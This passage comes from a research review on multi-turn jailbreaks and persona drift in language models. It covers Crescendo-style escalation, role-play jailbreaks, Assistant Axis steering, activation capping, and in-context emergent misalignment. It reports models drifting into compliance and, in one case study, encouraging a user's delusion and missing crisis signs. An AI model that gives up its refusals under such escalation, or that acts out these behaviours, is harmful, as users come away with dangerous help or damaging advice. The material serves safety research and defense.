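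Llama Guard labelled many of the user's early messages unsafe, but after 15 to 20 exchanges it labelled about half or more of the messages safe, while the model's replies kept getting worse. Salmani and Lewis argue that the conversation history must influence the replies, because if only the latest message mattered, the replies should have recovered as the messages grew milder. They also warn that a message can sound harmless and still serve the same goal, as the last request in a Crescendo attack does.

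The messages may also have grown milder because the copy playing the user was slipping out of its role. *Persistent Personas?* (2026) tested eight models and found that their assigned personas faded over long dialogues, with answers becoming more like those the models give with no persona. If the same thing happened here, one copy of the model was drifting back towards the default assistant while the other was giving less and less safe answers. That would weaken any claim that long conversations generally pull models away from their default persona.

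The design can't identify the cause of the decline, as Salmani and Lewis acknowledge. Conversation length, repeated requests and the model's earlier answers all increase together, and the study has no control conversation of equal length without a harmful goal. It also covers only two goals and uses one classifier. If the classifier reads each reply together with the increasingly hostile conversation before it, it may label a reply unsafe late in the conversation that it would have labeled safe early on.

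### What an average leaves open

Salmani and Lewis report the share of safe replies at each point, but not whether individual conversations went back to safe answers. The averages still rule out the simplest kind of permanent flip, in which every conversation has the same chance of flipping at each reply and none returns. For GPT-OSS-20B on medical advice, the share of safe replies fell from 90% to 46% over five replies, which implies a chance of about 13% per reply. At that rate, only 0.1% of replies would still be safe after another 45, but the actual figure was 28%. The same calculation predicts that less than 1% would still be safe for all six rows of the table.

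A curve that passes through all three of GPT-OSS-20B's figures is

share of safe replies at reply n = 0.28 + 0.62 × 0.78^(n−1).

The two-state model produces this curve if, at each reply, 16% of the unflipped conversations flip and 6% of the flipped ones return. A flipped conversation would take about 16 replies to return, on average. But the same curve results if 28% of conversations can never flip and the others flip at a rate of 22% per reply and never return. Averages therefore can't distinguish a ratchet that releases fairly often from an absorbing flip. Neither version fits perfectly, because the curve is flat after about 20 replies, while Salmani and Lewis describe a slow decline that continued much longer.

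Classifier errors are another possible explanation. If Llama Guard missed 15% of unsafe replies, all of Gemma's conversations about medical advice could have flipped permanently. Such errors can't easily explain Llama's 44% on weapons, because the classifier would have to miss nearly half of the unsafe replies.

*Seeing the Forest for the Trees* (2026) found that a two-state model with transitions in both directions closely matched how conversations moved between agreement and disagreement from turn to turn. Salmani and Lewis labelled about 127,500 replies for each model and goal in the long conversations, so they could test for movement in both directions by counting how often a safe reply followed an unsafe one.

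### How often models go back to refusing

Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026) did count such transitions in *Old Habits Die Hard*, though without a persistent attacker. They asked three open models series of questions from two datasets of harmful requests and detected refusals by searching for typical phrases. After a refusal, the models refused the next question about 90% of the time. After an answer without a refusal, they did so 33% of the time on one dataset and 30% on the other.

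In these conversations, the models left the refusing state at a rate of about 0.1 per turn and returned to it at about 0.3, which is the reverse of a ratchet. The comparison is limited because the user never pressed the model after a refusal. Also, an answer without a refusal phrase was not always a lapse, since a model can respond to a harmful question with a safe explanation.

Simhi and colleagues found that when similar questions were placed next to each other, a model was 57 to 59 percentage points more likely to refuse after a refusal than after an answer. Most of this gap disappeared when they shuffled the questions. The original gap may therefore largely reflect similar questions drawing the same response, rather than an effect of the model's previous answer.

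They also ran a better test on Llama 3.1 8B, comparing answers to the same question after different previous turns. The difference was 17 points on one dataset and 5 on the other. Most of the apparent persistence therefore seems to have come from the questions, although the larger figures are averages over three models. Turns two or three steps back also had a much smaller effect than the previous turn. In the Waluigi example, by contrast, a lapse counts in full until about 16 good turns have cancelled it.

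Yang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Many-Turn Jailbreaking*, studied the turn after a successful jailbreak. They used four published single-turn attacks on 15 models from 2023 and 2024. Whenever an attack succeeded, they asked 11 general follow-up questions about the answer. Averaged over the models, 53% to 65% of these follow-ups drew a harmful answer, depending on the attack. Koala 7B, an early open model, gave harmful answers to at least 80% of the follow-ups, while Llama 2 7B Chat did so for 14% to 25% and Claude 3 Sonnet for 10% to 18%.

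In the more cautious models, harmful answers therefore usually stopped straight away, even though the attack and the model's own harmful answer were still in the context. These cases aren't all refusals, because the follow-ups were generic and a model could have answered some of them harmlessly.

The researchers also followed each attack with harmful questions on unrelated subjects, and the models gave harmful answers to 20% to 29% of them. They suggest that a jailbroken model might become generally harmful, as the persona account would predict. But they asked the unrelated questions whether or not the attack had worked, and they didn't compare the answers with those in a new conversation. Zephyr, which answered 65% to 72% of the unrelated questions, might well have answered most of them without any attack. The rate for related questions isn't comparable either, because it includes only conversations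 in which the model had already complied.

### Hysteresis after false claims

Hysteresis is an effect of past input that remains after someone withdraws or reverses that input. Shnaidman (2026), in *Reset Is Not Recovery*, measured it with factual questions instead of forbidden requests. In each conversation, the user argued for one particular wrong answer to a multiple-choice question, first as a mild suggestion and then more and more insistently, and the model replied each time. The user then asked the model to ignore all this and answer from factual knowledge. The hysteresis gap is

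gap = P(wrong answer after the reset) − P(same wrong answer in a clean conversation).

The clean conversation provides a baseline, since a model may give some wrong answers a high probability even without pressure. Shnaidman tested seven open models on two sets of 500 questions. On the harder set, Mistral 7B gave the wrong answer a probability of 9% in a clean conversation, 92% under pressure and 75% after the reset, so the gap between the reset and clean conversations was 0.66. On the set of common misconceptions, the figures for Qwen2.5-7B were 10%, 93% and 11%, a gap of 0.01. Among the four models with detailed results, the reset undid between 20% and 99% of the shift.

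Shnaidman then compared the reset with other ways of bringing the model back.

| Recovery operation | Is the old conversation still there? | Pairs restored |
|---|---|---|
| User asks the model to ignore the pressure | Yes | 2 of 14 |
| User admits the claim was wrong | Yes | 2 of 14 |
| A system instruction resets the conversation | Yes | 2 of 14 |
| Model checks its own answer | Yes | 3 of 14 |
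| A neutral summary replaces the history | In part | 11 of 14 |
| A reconstruction of the factual task replaces the history | In part | 12 of 14 |
| Software deletes the history or cuts out the pressure | No | 14 of 14 |

A pair counts as restored only if the gap is at most 0.025 and four other measures, including accuracy, are close to their clean values, so an operation can undo almost all of the shift and still fail. Deletion was nearly certain to pass, because without the old text the model receives almost the same input as in a clean conversation. Its success confirms that the leftover effect comes from the text.

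For the five pairs with large gaps, Shnaidman also removed the pressure in stages while keeping the reset at the end. The average gap was 0.46 with the full history, 0.41 without the most insistent turn, 0.28 without the two most insistent turns, and 0.001 with all the pressure removed. The mildest suggestion and the model's reply to it were enough to preserve 60% of the gap.

In a control with neutral conversations, the gap was −0.007, so length had no effect. This is evidence against context accumulation as the cause, at least for factual answers. In a second control, the conversations mentioned the false answer without a user pushing for it, and the gaps were 0.05 to 0.17, compared with 0.30 when the user did push.

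Shnaidman's last recovery operation kept the whole history but added a block of trusted evidence. Accuracy was 92.9%, compared with 36.8% after an ordinary reset, and the share of questions on which the model followed the user's wrong answer was 4.3%, compared with 41.2%. The evidence came from the benchmark's reference answers, so the models mainly had to accept it, and Shnaidman presents the result as an upper limit. It still shows that the shift can be reversed, because new text can outweigh the old.

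Hysteresis alone doesn't establish a ratchet either. The user pushed several times and took it back only once, so a model that gave equal weight to pushes in either direction would also keep part of the shift. To show a ratchet, an experiment would have to find that a push towards the wrong answer has a larger effect than an equally strong push back.

### Why a false belief is only a partial analogue

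In the detective example, a user might persuade the chatbot that the gardener is the murderer. The chatbot would then have a false belief, but it may be as careful about spoilers as before. Giving in to an insistent user is also a common fault of helpful assistants, so a model can do it without leaving its assistant persona.

Trusted evidence can supply the right answer to a factual question, but nothing in a conversation can prove to a model which character it is playing. The nearest equivalent is a reminder of its role. Developers also train refusals directly, so refusals may recover more or less readily than factual answers. Shnaidman's models were all open and small or medium-sized, and most were at least a generation old.

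False beliefs resemble task framing more than a change of persona, because in both false beliefs and task framing the model accepts something the user has said. The task-framing explanation seemed to predict that the model would recover quickly once the user dropped the story. But Shnaidman's users explicitly withdrew their claims, and the claims still influenced the model in most pairs. If a story the model has accepted can keep influencing it after the user retracts it, slow recovery after an escalation attack would be weak evidence for a persona shift.

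The results don't clearly support the persona account either. The conversation history contained both the user's claims and the model's replies agreeing with them, and Shnaidman notes that the experiment doesn't separate their effects. A model might stick to the wrong answer because the user gave it or because the model had already agreed with it. Even in the second case, the model might only be staying consistent with its earlier replies.

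### Reminding a model of its role

In *CONTEXTECHO*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) tried to reverse a shift in how models present themselves. They collected 57 long sessions with AI coding agents, most of them software work. They copied each conversation at various points and asked the model an unrelated question, such as what its favourite programming language was. In a new chat, a model tends to answer that it has no preferences, but after a long session it may name a language. A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 3 for how closely it matched the assistant's usual manner. The control was meaningless text of the same length as the conversation.

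In tests with one of these sessions, 17 of 23 models scored at least 0.3 points lower than their control. The shift was already present at the earliest points measured and didn't grow with the length of the session, so accumulation explains it poorly. Unrelated real sessions caused similar shifts, which suggests that real working conversations in general have this effect. The sizes of these shifts are uncertain, since five judges disagreed even on the direction of the average shift for one model.

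The coding software replaced the conversation with a summary 169 times during the sessions. These summaries changed the shift by only 0.03 points on average. Shnaidman's neutral summaries worked much better, but they deliberately left out the user's false claims, while a coding summary has to preserve the work.

A single inserted exchange of about 78 tokens, reminding the model that it is an AI assistant and showing the expected style of answer, brought nearly all the models back to about the top of the scale. The effect didn't fade over the stretches that Ding and colleagues tested. However, the reminder came close to supplying the answer, as Shnaidman's evidence did, because it included the statement that the model has no preferences, and many of the questions that followed were about its preferences. On separate tests of output format, inserted text unrelated to the persona worked just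 as well, so Ding and colleagues consider the reminder a general reset.

Because 78 tokens can undo the shift, it is not much of a ratchet. But a model can admit to liking Python without having become a bad character, and Ding and colleagues didn't test whether it would also comply with harmful requests. They say they measure outward manner, and they don't assume that an underlying persona has changed.

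The default assistant can also return when nobody asks for it. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) gave long-running agents a persona through standing instructions. The agents had no failures in 20 trials when the software repeated these instructions at every turn. When it left them out, some agents carried on as before, but all ten that were asked directly about their identity said they were Claude, even though the conversation still described the persona.

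The surrounding software may have encouraged this by identifying the agent as Claude. Still, the result is a warning for experiments on recovery, since normal behaviour did not mean the persona had returned. Similarly, a model that starts refusing again after an escalation attack might still differ from how it was at the start.

### Attractor states

The Waluigi Collapse Conjecture describes bad characters as attractor states, which a conversation enters and does not leave. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) looked for attractors in 20-turn debates between models on 20 controversial topics. They represented each message's meaning and style as 384 numbers and tracked how those numbers changed from message to message.

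When a model debated a copy of itself, the messages moved towards a region typical of that model. Models started close together and drifted apart, and the distance from each model's final region to its nearest neighbour was greater than the spread of its own endpoints. The pattern also appeared without assigned sides, and repeated runs of selected debates ended in similar places. So the models do enter characteristic states in long conversations, but the states differ in harmless ways. For instance, Claude Haiku tended to comment on the conversation itself, and Grok 4.1 was the most combative.

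When different models debated each other, they ended up on average about 24% closer together than when each debated itself. Claude Haiku moved 27% of the way towards its partners' endpoints, while GPT-4.1 nano moved 67%. A persistent partner can evidently hold a model away from the state it would otherwise settle into. Ko and Geiping do not remove the partner afterwards to see whether the model goes back, so their main results are better evidence about how models enter such states than about how they leave them.

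Ko and Geiping also cite a stronger case that Anthropic reported in 2025. When two copies of Claude Opus 4 talked to each other freely, more than 90% of the conversations moved through philosophy and mutual gratitude towards a nearly wordless exchange of symbols. This pattern looks more like a state that conversations cannot leave. But nobody was trying to steer the models elsewhere, and the models did not behave badly on the way there.

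In *Where is the Mind?*, the philosophers Beckmann and Butlin (2026) treat the assistant and an "evil" persona as separate basins, and suggest that the evil basin is hard to leave once a conversation has moved a model into it. They cite *In context learning alone can induce weird generalisation* (Berczi, Kim and colleagues, 2026), but that paper tested reversal on personas produced by training rather than by conversation.

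Berczi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 90 harmless facts about Adolf Hitler's life, which made it answer as Hitler and lowered its scores for good values on other questions. They then added examples to the prompt in which an assistant answers as an ordinary AI. These examples recovered 68% of the lost score when the model had been trained for two passes through the data, but only 14% after five passes. A persona can therefore be easy or hard to reverse depending on how strongly training has fixed it. An escalation attack doesn't change the weights, so the 14% result is weak evidence about how hard its effects are to reverse.

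They also built up the persona using only examples in the context, and describe the result as largely role-play because the models often recognise that the user wants them to work out a character and imitate it. A persona may be easier to drop when the model has recognised it as a role.

They also trained a version of GPT-4.1 to adopt the persona only when a special marker was present. Examples of ordinary AI answers that carried the marker reduced the persona from 60% to 0%, while the same kind of examples without the marker raised it to 72%. If models separate contexts in this way, changing the subject after an attack might restore normal behaviour without affecting how the model treats the subject of the attack.

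### Testing the return directly

The closest evidence on returning a model to refusal comes from related experiments. In the tests with edited histories, forged refusals lowered later compliance, but the model had not complied beforehand. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) restored refusal in a small model within a single reply by transplanting the model's own internal refusal state, which a user cannot do through conversation. Salmani and Lewis recommend that safety evaluations measure recovery after partial compliance.

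A direct test would take conversations in which an attack has just succeeded and continue each one in several ways, such as with ordinary talk, an admission that the cover story was false, or a reminder of the assistant's role. Each continuation would end with a forbidden request that the model had refused in a new conversation. Like the other tests, this one would need controls of equal length and some requests on unrelated subjects to tell the three explanations apart.

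The test also needs a definition of return. *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* (2026), a study of models that repeatedly process their own output, distinguishes a "switch", in which the final state differs after text is injected, from a "persistent escape", in which the change lasts. One refusal after a jailbreak might only be a switch, or a mistake by the judge. Requiring several refusals in a row would reduce both problems.

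A test with 100 flipped conversations, each continued for 30 turns, would be manageable. If the return rate were 2% per turn, about 45 of them would return at least once. If none did, the rate would very likely be below 0.1% per turn, assuming it was similar across conversations. That would not prove that the flip is absorbing, but few ordinary users would see the model recover.

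## Measuring the persona inside the model

A harmful answer can look the same whether a model has changed its persona, accepted a cover story or continued a pattern. Measuring the model's internal activity could distinguish these cases if the measurement tracked the persona separately from compliance. Lu and colleagues made the most detailed attempt, using Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, open models whose internal activity researchers can record.

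### The Assistant Axis

Lu and colleagues started with 275 roles, including editor, consultant, jester and ghost. They told each model in five ways to play each role, and asked it the same 240 questions each time. Different characters should answer these questions differently, such as when asked what they think of people who take credit for others' work. A judge model then marked whether each answer expressed the role. The researchers discarded the answers that didn't, then averaged the model's activity over the rest to get a vector (a long list of numbers) for each role. They made another vector from answers in which the model behaved normally.

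They then looked for the direction along which the role vectors differed most. In all three models it ran from theatrical or fantastical characters, such as bard and ghost, to sober professional ones, such as reviewer and consultant. The models ordered the roles along it in nearly the same way, with correlations above 0.92. The vector for normal behaviour lay almost at the professional end. Lu and colleagues therefore defined an Assistant Axis:

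Assistant Axis = average activity in normal behaviour − average of the vectors for fully played roles.

A model's position on the axis is the projection of its activity onto this direction. The projection is high when the activity resembles the model's default behaviour and falls as the activity becomes more like role-play.

Post-training doesn't seem to create this axis from nothing, which fits the persona account. When Lu and colleagues passed the same answers through the base version of Gemma, which had no chat training, they found nearly the same main direction. Pushing the base versions of Gemma and Llama towards the Assistant end made them more likely to describe themselves as therapists, consultants and other helpful people.

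The measure is coarse, however. The directions along which the roles differ explain only 19% to 34% of the variation in the models' activity during ordinary chat. The axis also measures how far a role is from the default, not how evil it is, so the angel and the demon are about equally far away.

### What steering changes

To test whether position along the axis affects behaviour, Lu and colleagues steered the models by adding a multiple of the axis to their activations as they wrote. They first assigned 50 roles that models usually play while still describing themselves as AI. When steered away from the Assistant end, the models were more likely to stop identifying as AI. Qwen, for example, was told to be an economist and claimed to have been born in São Paulo. With stronger steering, the models often wrote in mystical, poetic prose whatever their role.

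The researchers then used 1,100 jailbreaks that tell the model to play someone who would gladly help with a harmful request. These produced harmful answers 65% to 89% of the time, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the same questions without the role. Steering towards the Assistant end significantly reduced the harmful answers, usually by making the model give a harmless answer rather than refuse. Steering away from it increased them only slightly, perhaps because the rates were already high.

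This is causal evidence that a model's position on the axis affects its willingness to do harm, which attack success rates can't provide. But the attacks were chosen because they change the persona, so results from attacks that assign the model a villain persona don't show that an escalation attack creates one.

### Drift by type of conversation

Persona drift is movement away from the Assistant end during a conversation. Lu and colleagues tested three models by having three stronger models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations in each of four areas. The simulated users did not try to jailbreak the tested models. During coding and writing help, the tested models moved slightly but stayed in their normal range. They moved much further away in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. This pattern held for all three tested models with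 all three simulated users.

Models moved away from the Assistant end when users pressed them to reflect on their own nature, disclosed emotional pain or asked for writing in a particular voice. They stayed near it when users asked for explanations, practical instructions or edits to a text.

In Lu and colleagues' results, requests to explain something or rework an explanation keep the model in its assistant persona. Crescendo attacks consist mostly of such requests, which is a problem for the persona account of these attacks. Lu and colleagues didn't measure the axis during a Crescendo attack, so it remains open whether the subject matter affects the persona more than the form of the request does.

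Coding conversations may not stay safe indefinitely. Ding and colleagues found shifts in manner in sessions far longer than 15 turns, including one with 1,242. Depending on the model, the shifts ranged from a slight move towards the usual manner to a loss of 0.83 points on the three-point scale. However, a model could change its manner without moving far along the axis.

### Does the past position matter?

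The finding most directly relevant to a ratchet comes from Lu and colleagues, who converted about 15,000 user messages for each model into numbers that represent their meaning, and tested how well those numbers predicted the model's next reply. They predicted the reply's position on the axis well, with an R² (the share of variation explained) of 0.53 to 0.77, but predicted the change in position since the previous reply poorly, with an R² of 0.10.

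Lu and colleagues conclude that the model's position depends mostly on the latest message and much less on where the model was before. In their data, the latest message predicts the model's position well but predicts the size of the shift poorly. If each message instead pushed the model a certain distance from wherever it was, the message would predict the shift well and the position poorly, because the position would also depend on every earlier push.

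If the persona ratcheted strongly, the latest message should also be a poor predictor of the model's position. After a disturbing exchange, the model would stay far from the Assistant end even when the user returned to a question about spreadsheets, so the same question would go with a normal position in one conversation and an abnormal one in another. An R² as high as 0.77 leaves limited room for such differences.

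The weakness in this inference is that user messages aren't independent of the conversation, as Lu and colleagues note. A distressed user writes distressed messages from beginning to end, so each message is evidence of what the earlier conversation was like, and even a perfect ratchet could produce the reported figures.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all conversations are therapy-like, and that in these the model moves one unit away from the Assistant end at each of ten turns and never returns. In the other half it doesn't move. Every measurement also contains random noise with a variance of 1.125. A message that reveals only the type of conversation would then explain

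- 7.56 / 12.81 = 59% of the variation in position
- 0.25 / 2.50 = 10% of the variation in the change from turn to turn.

Both figures match the published results, although the model in this example never recovers. The regression can't rule out a ratchet because few of the simulated users went back to ordinary topics after a disturbing one. A direct test would send the same ordinary message after a conversation that caused drift and after one that didn't, then compare the model's positions.

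One case study by Lu and colleagues comes close to testing for a ratchet. They used a role-play jailbreak to turn Qwen into a broker of inside information. The model's position fell when it answered unethical requests and when it invented a personal history. It rose when the user asked for ordinary explanations, such as how a hobby investor should do research, and after enough of these it returned to the normal range. The researchers take this as evidence of an Assistant attractor, the reverse of what the Waluigi Collapse Conjecture predicts.

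The model's behaviour recovered less completely than its position on the axis. It had consistently complied with earlier harmful requests, and at this point it refused the next one in about half of the repeated runs. That is too much recovery for an absorbing flip, but the model would probably have refused far more often in a new conversation, so some effect of the jailbreak seems to have remained after its position on the axis looked normal. This evidence comes from a single conversation, and the researchers didn't report how many ordinary questions it would take for the model to return fully to refusing.

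### A role first, a harmful question second

Lu and colleagues also tested whether a model's position predicts its behaviour on a new subject. They built 2,750 opening turns by combining the 275 roles with ten harmless questions. They followed each opening with 440 unrelated harmful questions, such as how to carry out a ransomware attack, asking each in a separate conversation.

The further the first reply was from the Assistant end, the more often the second reply was harmful. The correlation was 0.39 to 0.52, depending on the model, so position explained about 15% to 27% of the variation between openings in how often the second reply was harmful. Replies near the Assistant end were very rarely followed by harmful ones. Characters far from that end differed greatly in how harmful their answers were. The demon gave more harmful answers than the angel, although they were at a similar distance.

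Task framing doesn't easily explain this pattern, because an instruction to play a bard or a ghost provides no legitimate reason to ask for ransomware. The pattern looks more like a persona that lasts for at least one turn and affects responses to unrelated requests. However, the role instruction was still in the conversation at the second turn. The model may have kept following it, in which case its position on the axis shows only how strongly the instruction influenced it. A fictional role can also work as a task framing if the model treats everything the character says as part of a story.

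The test also assigns the model a role at the start, while an escalation attack would have to produce the change through the model's own partial compliance. A comparable experiment would replace the role with three or four turns of escalation and keep the unrelated second question.

### Holding the model in place

Activation capping prevents the model from moving too far from the Assistant end. At each token the method computes the position of the activity h on the axis v, and adds back whatever is missing below a floor τ:

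h ← h − v × min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0).

Here ⟨h, v⟩ is the position. If the floor is 5, the method adds 3 units along the axis when the position is 2 and changes nothing when the position is 7. Lu and colleagues set the floor near the assistant's average position and applied the method in 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

Capping cut harmful answers to the role-play jailbreaks by nearly 60%, or roughly 50% according to Anthropic's own summary, with no overall loss on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. A large part of the jailbreaks' effect remained. If they succeeded at the rates of 65% to 89% given above, a 60% cut would leave a success rate of 26% to 35%, still far above the rate without a role. Either the axis misses part of the persona, or these jailbreaks also work in ways that have little to do with persona.

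Lu and colleagues then applied capping to conversations that went wrong slowly. In one, a user came to believe that Qwen was becoming conscious. Qwen hedged at first but moved away from the Assistant end as the user kept pushing. By the time the user mentioned that relatives were worried, Qwen was encouraging the delusion. In two others, Qwen and Llama presented themselves as a distressed user's special companion and missed signs of a crisis. When the researchers replayed the same user messages with capping, the models hedged or suggested contact with other people.

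In these escalations, the user's messages stay fixed and only the model's internal position differs, so position contributes to the harm. They are also the best evidence that gradual conversation alone, with no assigned role, can move a persona. But the user pushed in the same direction throughout, so the model's low position could reflect the latest message at each turn, as the regression suggests, or the accumulated effect of all the messages. These users also wanted companionship or confirmation, whereas an attacker seeking forbidden instructions can keep the conversation dry and technical.

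### Refusals can weaken away from the axis

A model could also become compliant without leaving its assistant persona. Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, looked for an internal direction that corresponds to a compliant character in two open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Strengthening this direction made refusals much rarer. Removing it again brought refusals back, but removing a random direction didn't.

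The compliant direction and the direction that tracks refusal were both nearly perpendicular to the Assistant Axis. A model could therefore become far more willing to comply while its position on the axis hardly changed. This finding supports a link between persona and refusal, but a normal position on the axis doesn't rule out the careless character that might explain why Bullwinkel and colleagues' probe classified Crescendo answers as benign. A fall in the refusal signal, like the one in the STAR conversations, doesn't imply movement along the axis.

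The results come from small models, and much of their steered output was incoherent. The compliant direction came from instructions to be compliant, so it may represent obedience to the user as much as a character. Even so, researchers testing whether an escalation attack shifts a model's persona should measure more than one direction.

### Transfer to unrelated subjects

The clearest behavioural test for telling a persona shift from an effect of task framing is whether the model's compliance carries over to an unrelated forbidden topic. Of the two explanations, only a persona shift predicts that it will. Researchers could also run this test on commercial models, whose internal activity outsiders can't record.

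Most research on transfer concerns training. Emergent misalignment occurs when training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly on unrelated subjects. According to *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, models can learn to misbehave only on the narrow task, but a general tendency to misbehave is a more stable and efficient solution. Models may therefore learn a broad change of character more easily than one limited to a single task.

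Two other studies are evidence against a complete change of persona. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) found that misbehaviour weakened as questions became less similar to the training data, and was stronger when the training examples had the same advice-seeking form as the test questions. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) compared eight kinds of misbehaviour across 8 models and 13 training sets, and found that models with similar overall rates could misbehave in very different ways. If the models had all adopted a single "evil" persona, their misbehaviour should have been more uniform.

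For escalation attacks, the more relevant question is whether narrow bad behaviour in the context can have the same effect as training.

### Harmful answers as examples and as evidence

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, tested this with Gemini 3.1 Pro. They placed eight reckless answers, all about money or all about extreme sports, before a question from a standard set of 64. The same answers appeared either as worked examples of questions and responses, with an open slot for the next response, or as excerpts from documents. The researchers repeated this with ten separate sets of eight answers for each subject. A judge model counted a response as misaligned if it was coherent but scored below 30 out of 100 for alignment.

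After the worked examples about money, 30.6% of responses were misaligned, and after those about sports, 32.3% were. After the documents, the rates were 0.6% and 0.8%. The gap was almost as large on the 35 questions unrelated to money, danger, medicine or the law. For instance, when asked about loneliness after moving abroad, the model that had seen the examples advised cutting off friends and family at home. Human raters who didn't know which version they were reading found similar rates.

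Narrow examples in a prompt can therefore change a model's answers on unrelated subjects, as Afonin and colleagues had reported earlier. In a smaller test with one set of examples about money, two examples were enough for a rate of about 40%, and the rate fell to 8% with 64 examples because the model refused more often. The effect therefore doesn't require a very long prompt, and an escalation attack has room for two lapses.

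However, the document version had almost no effect, even though it contained the same harmful advice. The advice had to appear as behaviour that the model could continue. Liu and colleagues tested this further by putting the answers either in the assistant's own earlier turns, where an escalation attack leaves them, or in the output of a software tool. They then asked 35 new questions chosen to bring out bad traits, with and without an instruction to continue the earlier pattern. The table gives the share of misaligned responses, first for the examples about money and then for those about sports.

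| Where the harmful answers appear | Told to continue the pattern? | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Grok 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant's earlier turns | No | 4.8%, 1.0% | 0%, 0% |
| Assistant's earlier turns | Yes | 52.4%, 45.7% | 35.2%, 19.0% |
| Tool output | No | 0%, 1.0% | 0%, 0% |
| Tool output | Yes | 44.8%, 45.7% | 1.0%, 1.9% |

The first row matters most for the Waluigi argument. The assistant's own turns contained eight harmful answers, each an apparent lapse, yet without an instruction to continue, the models almost always answered unrelated questions normally. Even the highest figure in the row, 4.8%, implies a weight of only 16% on a bad character that lapses on 30% of its turns. If that weight started at 1%, each lapse multiplied its odds by about 1.4, far less than the factor of 300 in the Waluigi example.

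The pattern matches the experiment with forged harmful acts, in which a record of misconduct did not affect the strongest models until they were told to be consistent with it. Liu and colleagues' version is closer to an escalation attack because the record is in the assistant's own turns, although these turns are also forged.

When told to continue, Grok continued the pattern of harmful answers if they were in its own turns but mostly ignored the same answers in tool output, as the persona account predicts. Gemini continued the pattern wherever the answers appeared, which looks more like following the instruction.

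Liu and colleagues accept that ordinary instruction-following could explain their results. When they replaced the harmful documents with safe ones of equal length and gave the same instruction to continue, none of the responses were misaligned. A model that follows instructions would produce this contrast. The results from worked examples without an instruction are harder to explain that way, but a prompt of repeated questions and answers that ends in an empty slot also encourages the model to continue in the same style.

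Transfer to other subjects is therefore an incomplete test for a change of persona. It distinguishes such a change from the belief that a request is legitimate, because that belief shouldn't spread to other subjects. But the belief that the task is to answer recklessly would apply to any question, so transfer can't distinguish it from a change of persona.

GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 gave no misaligned responses after the examples. These were small screening tests of 32 responses per condition, so they could have missed a true rate of several percent, but not a rate like Gemini's. Grok's rate was about 11% to 13%. When a system message told Gemini to treat the block of text as untrusted evidence, attacks that had produced misaligned responses 40% to 56% of the time produced none in 105 attempts each. The message was present from the start, so it prevented the shift rather than reversing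 it.

All these questions were harmless and a model would normally answer them, so the tests measured bad advice, not the loss of refusals. In the many-shot experiments, harmful examples from one category did little to make models answer forbidden requests from another. Refusals may be harder to shift across subjects than the tone of ordinary advice.

### Harmless facts that suggest a character

Even harmless answers can suggest a character. *In context learning alone can induce weird generalisation* reports that Llama 3.3 70B began to identify as Hitler with about six harmless facts about him in its context and no training on them. The model's average alignment score on 38 other questions fell from about 91 to 74 out of 100. GPT-OSS 120B was the most resistant of the three open models compared.

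The same method produced almost no shift with lists of German cities, Israeli dishes or bird names, even with 90 examples. The researchers suggest that the examples must point to a coherent character the model already knows well from its training text. If so, an escalation attack could shift the persona only towards such a character. A corrupt or careless assistant might be familiar enough from fiction, but the experiment didn't include one.

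The researchers' early experiments suggest that models adopt personas more deeply through training than through examples. They have also seen cases where a model given examples seemed unaware that it was imitating anyone. Position on the Assistant Axis alone wouldn't distinguish these cases from role-play the model is aware of, since Lu and colleagues built the axis from instructed role-play.

Personas and tasks may not be sharply distinct inside the model. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) treats a persona as one kind of hidden task that a model infers from its context. It describes the model's activity as a weighted combination of vectors for different personas, and examines whether the weights move towards the right persona as statements from that persona accumulate. The same mathematics would describe a model working out which type of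 question to answer.

Liu and colleagues also looked for an internal cause of the effect. They found a direction in gpt-oss-20b that was strong when the context contained both harmful answers and an instruction to continue them, and weak when either was missing. Steering the model against this direction lowered misaligned responses from 20% to between 13% and 19%, no more than steering along random directions did. Steering toward it didn't increase misaligned responses. The direction was therefore correlated with the behaviour but didn't control it, whereas steering along the Assistant Axis did change how often models gave harmful answers.
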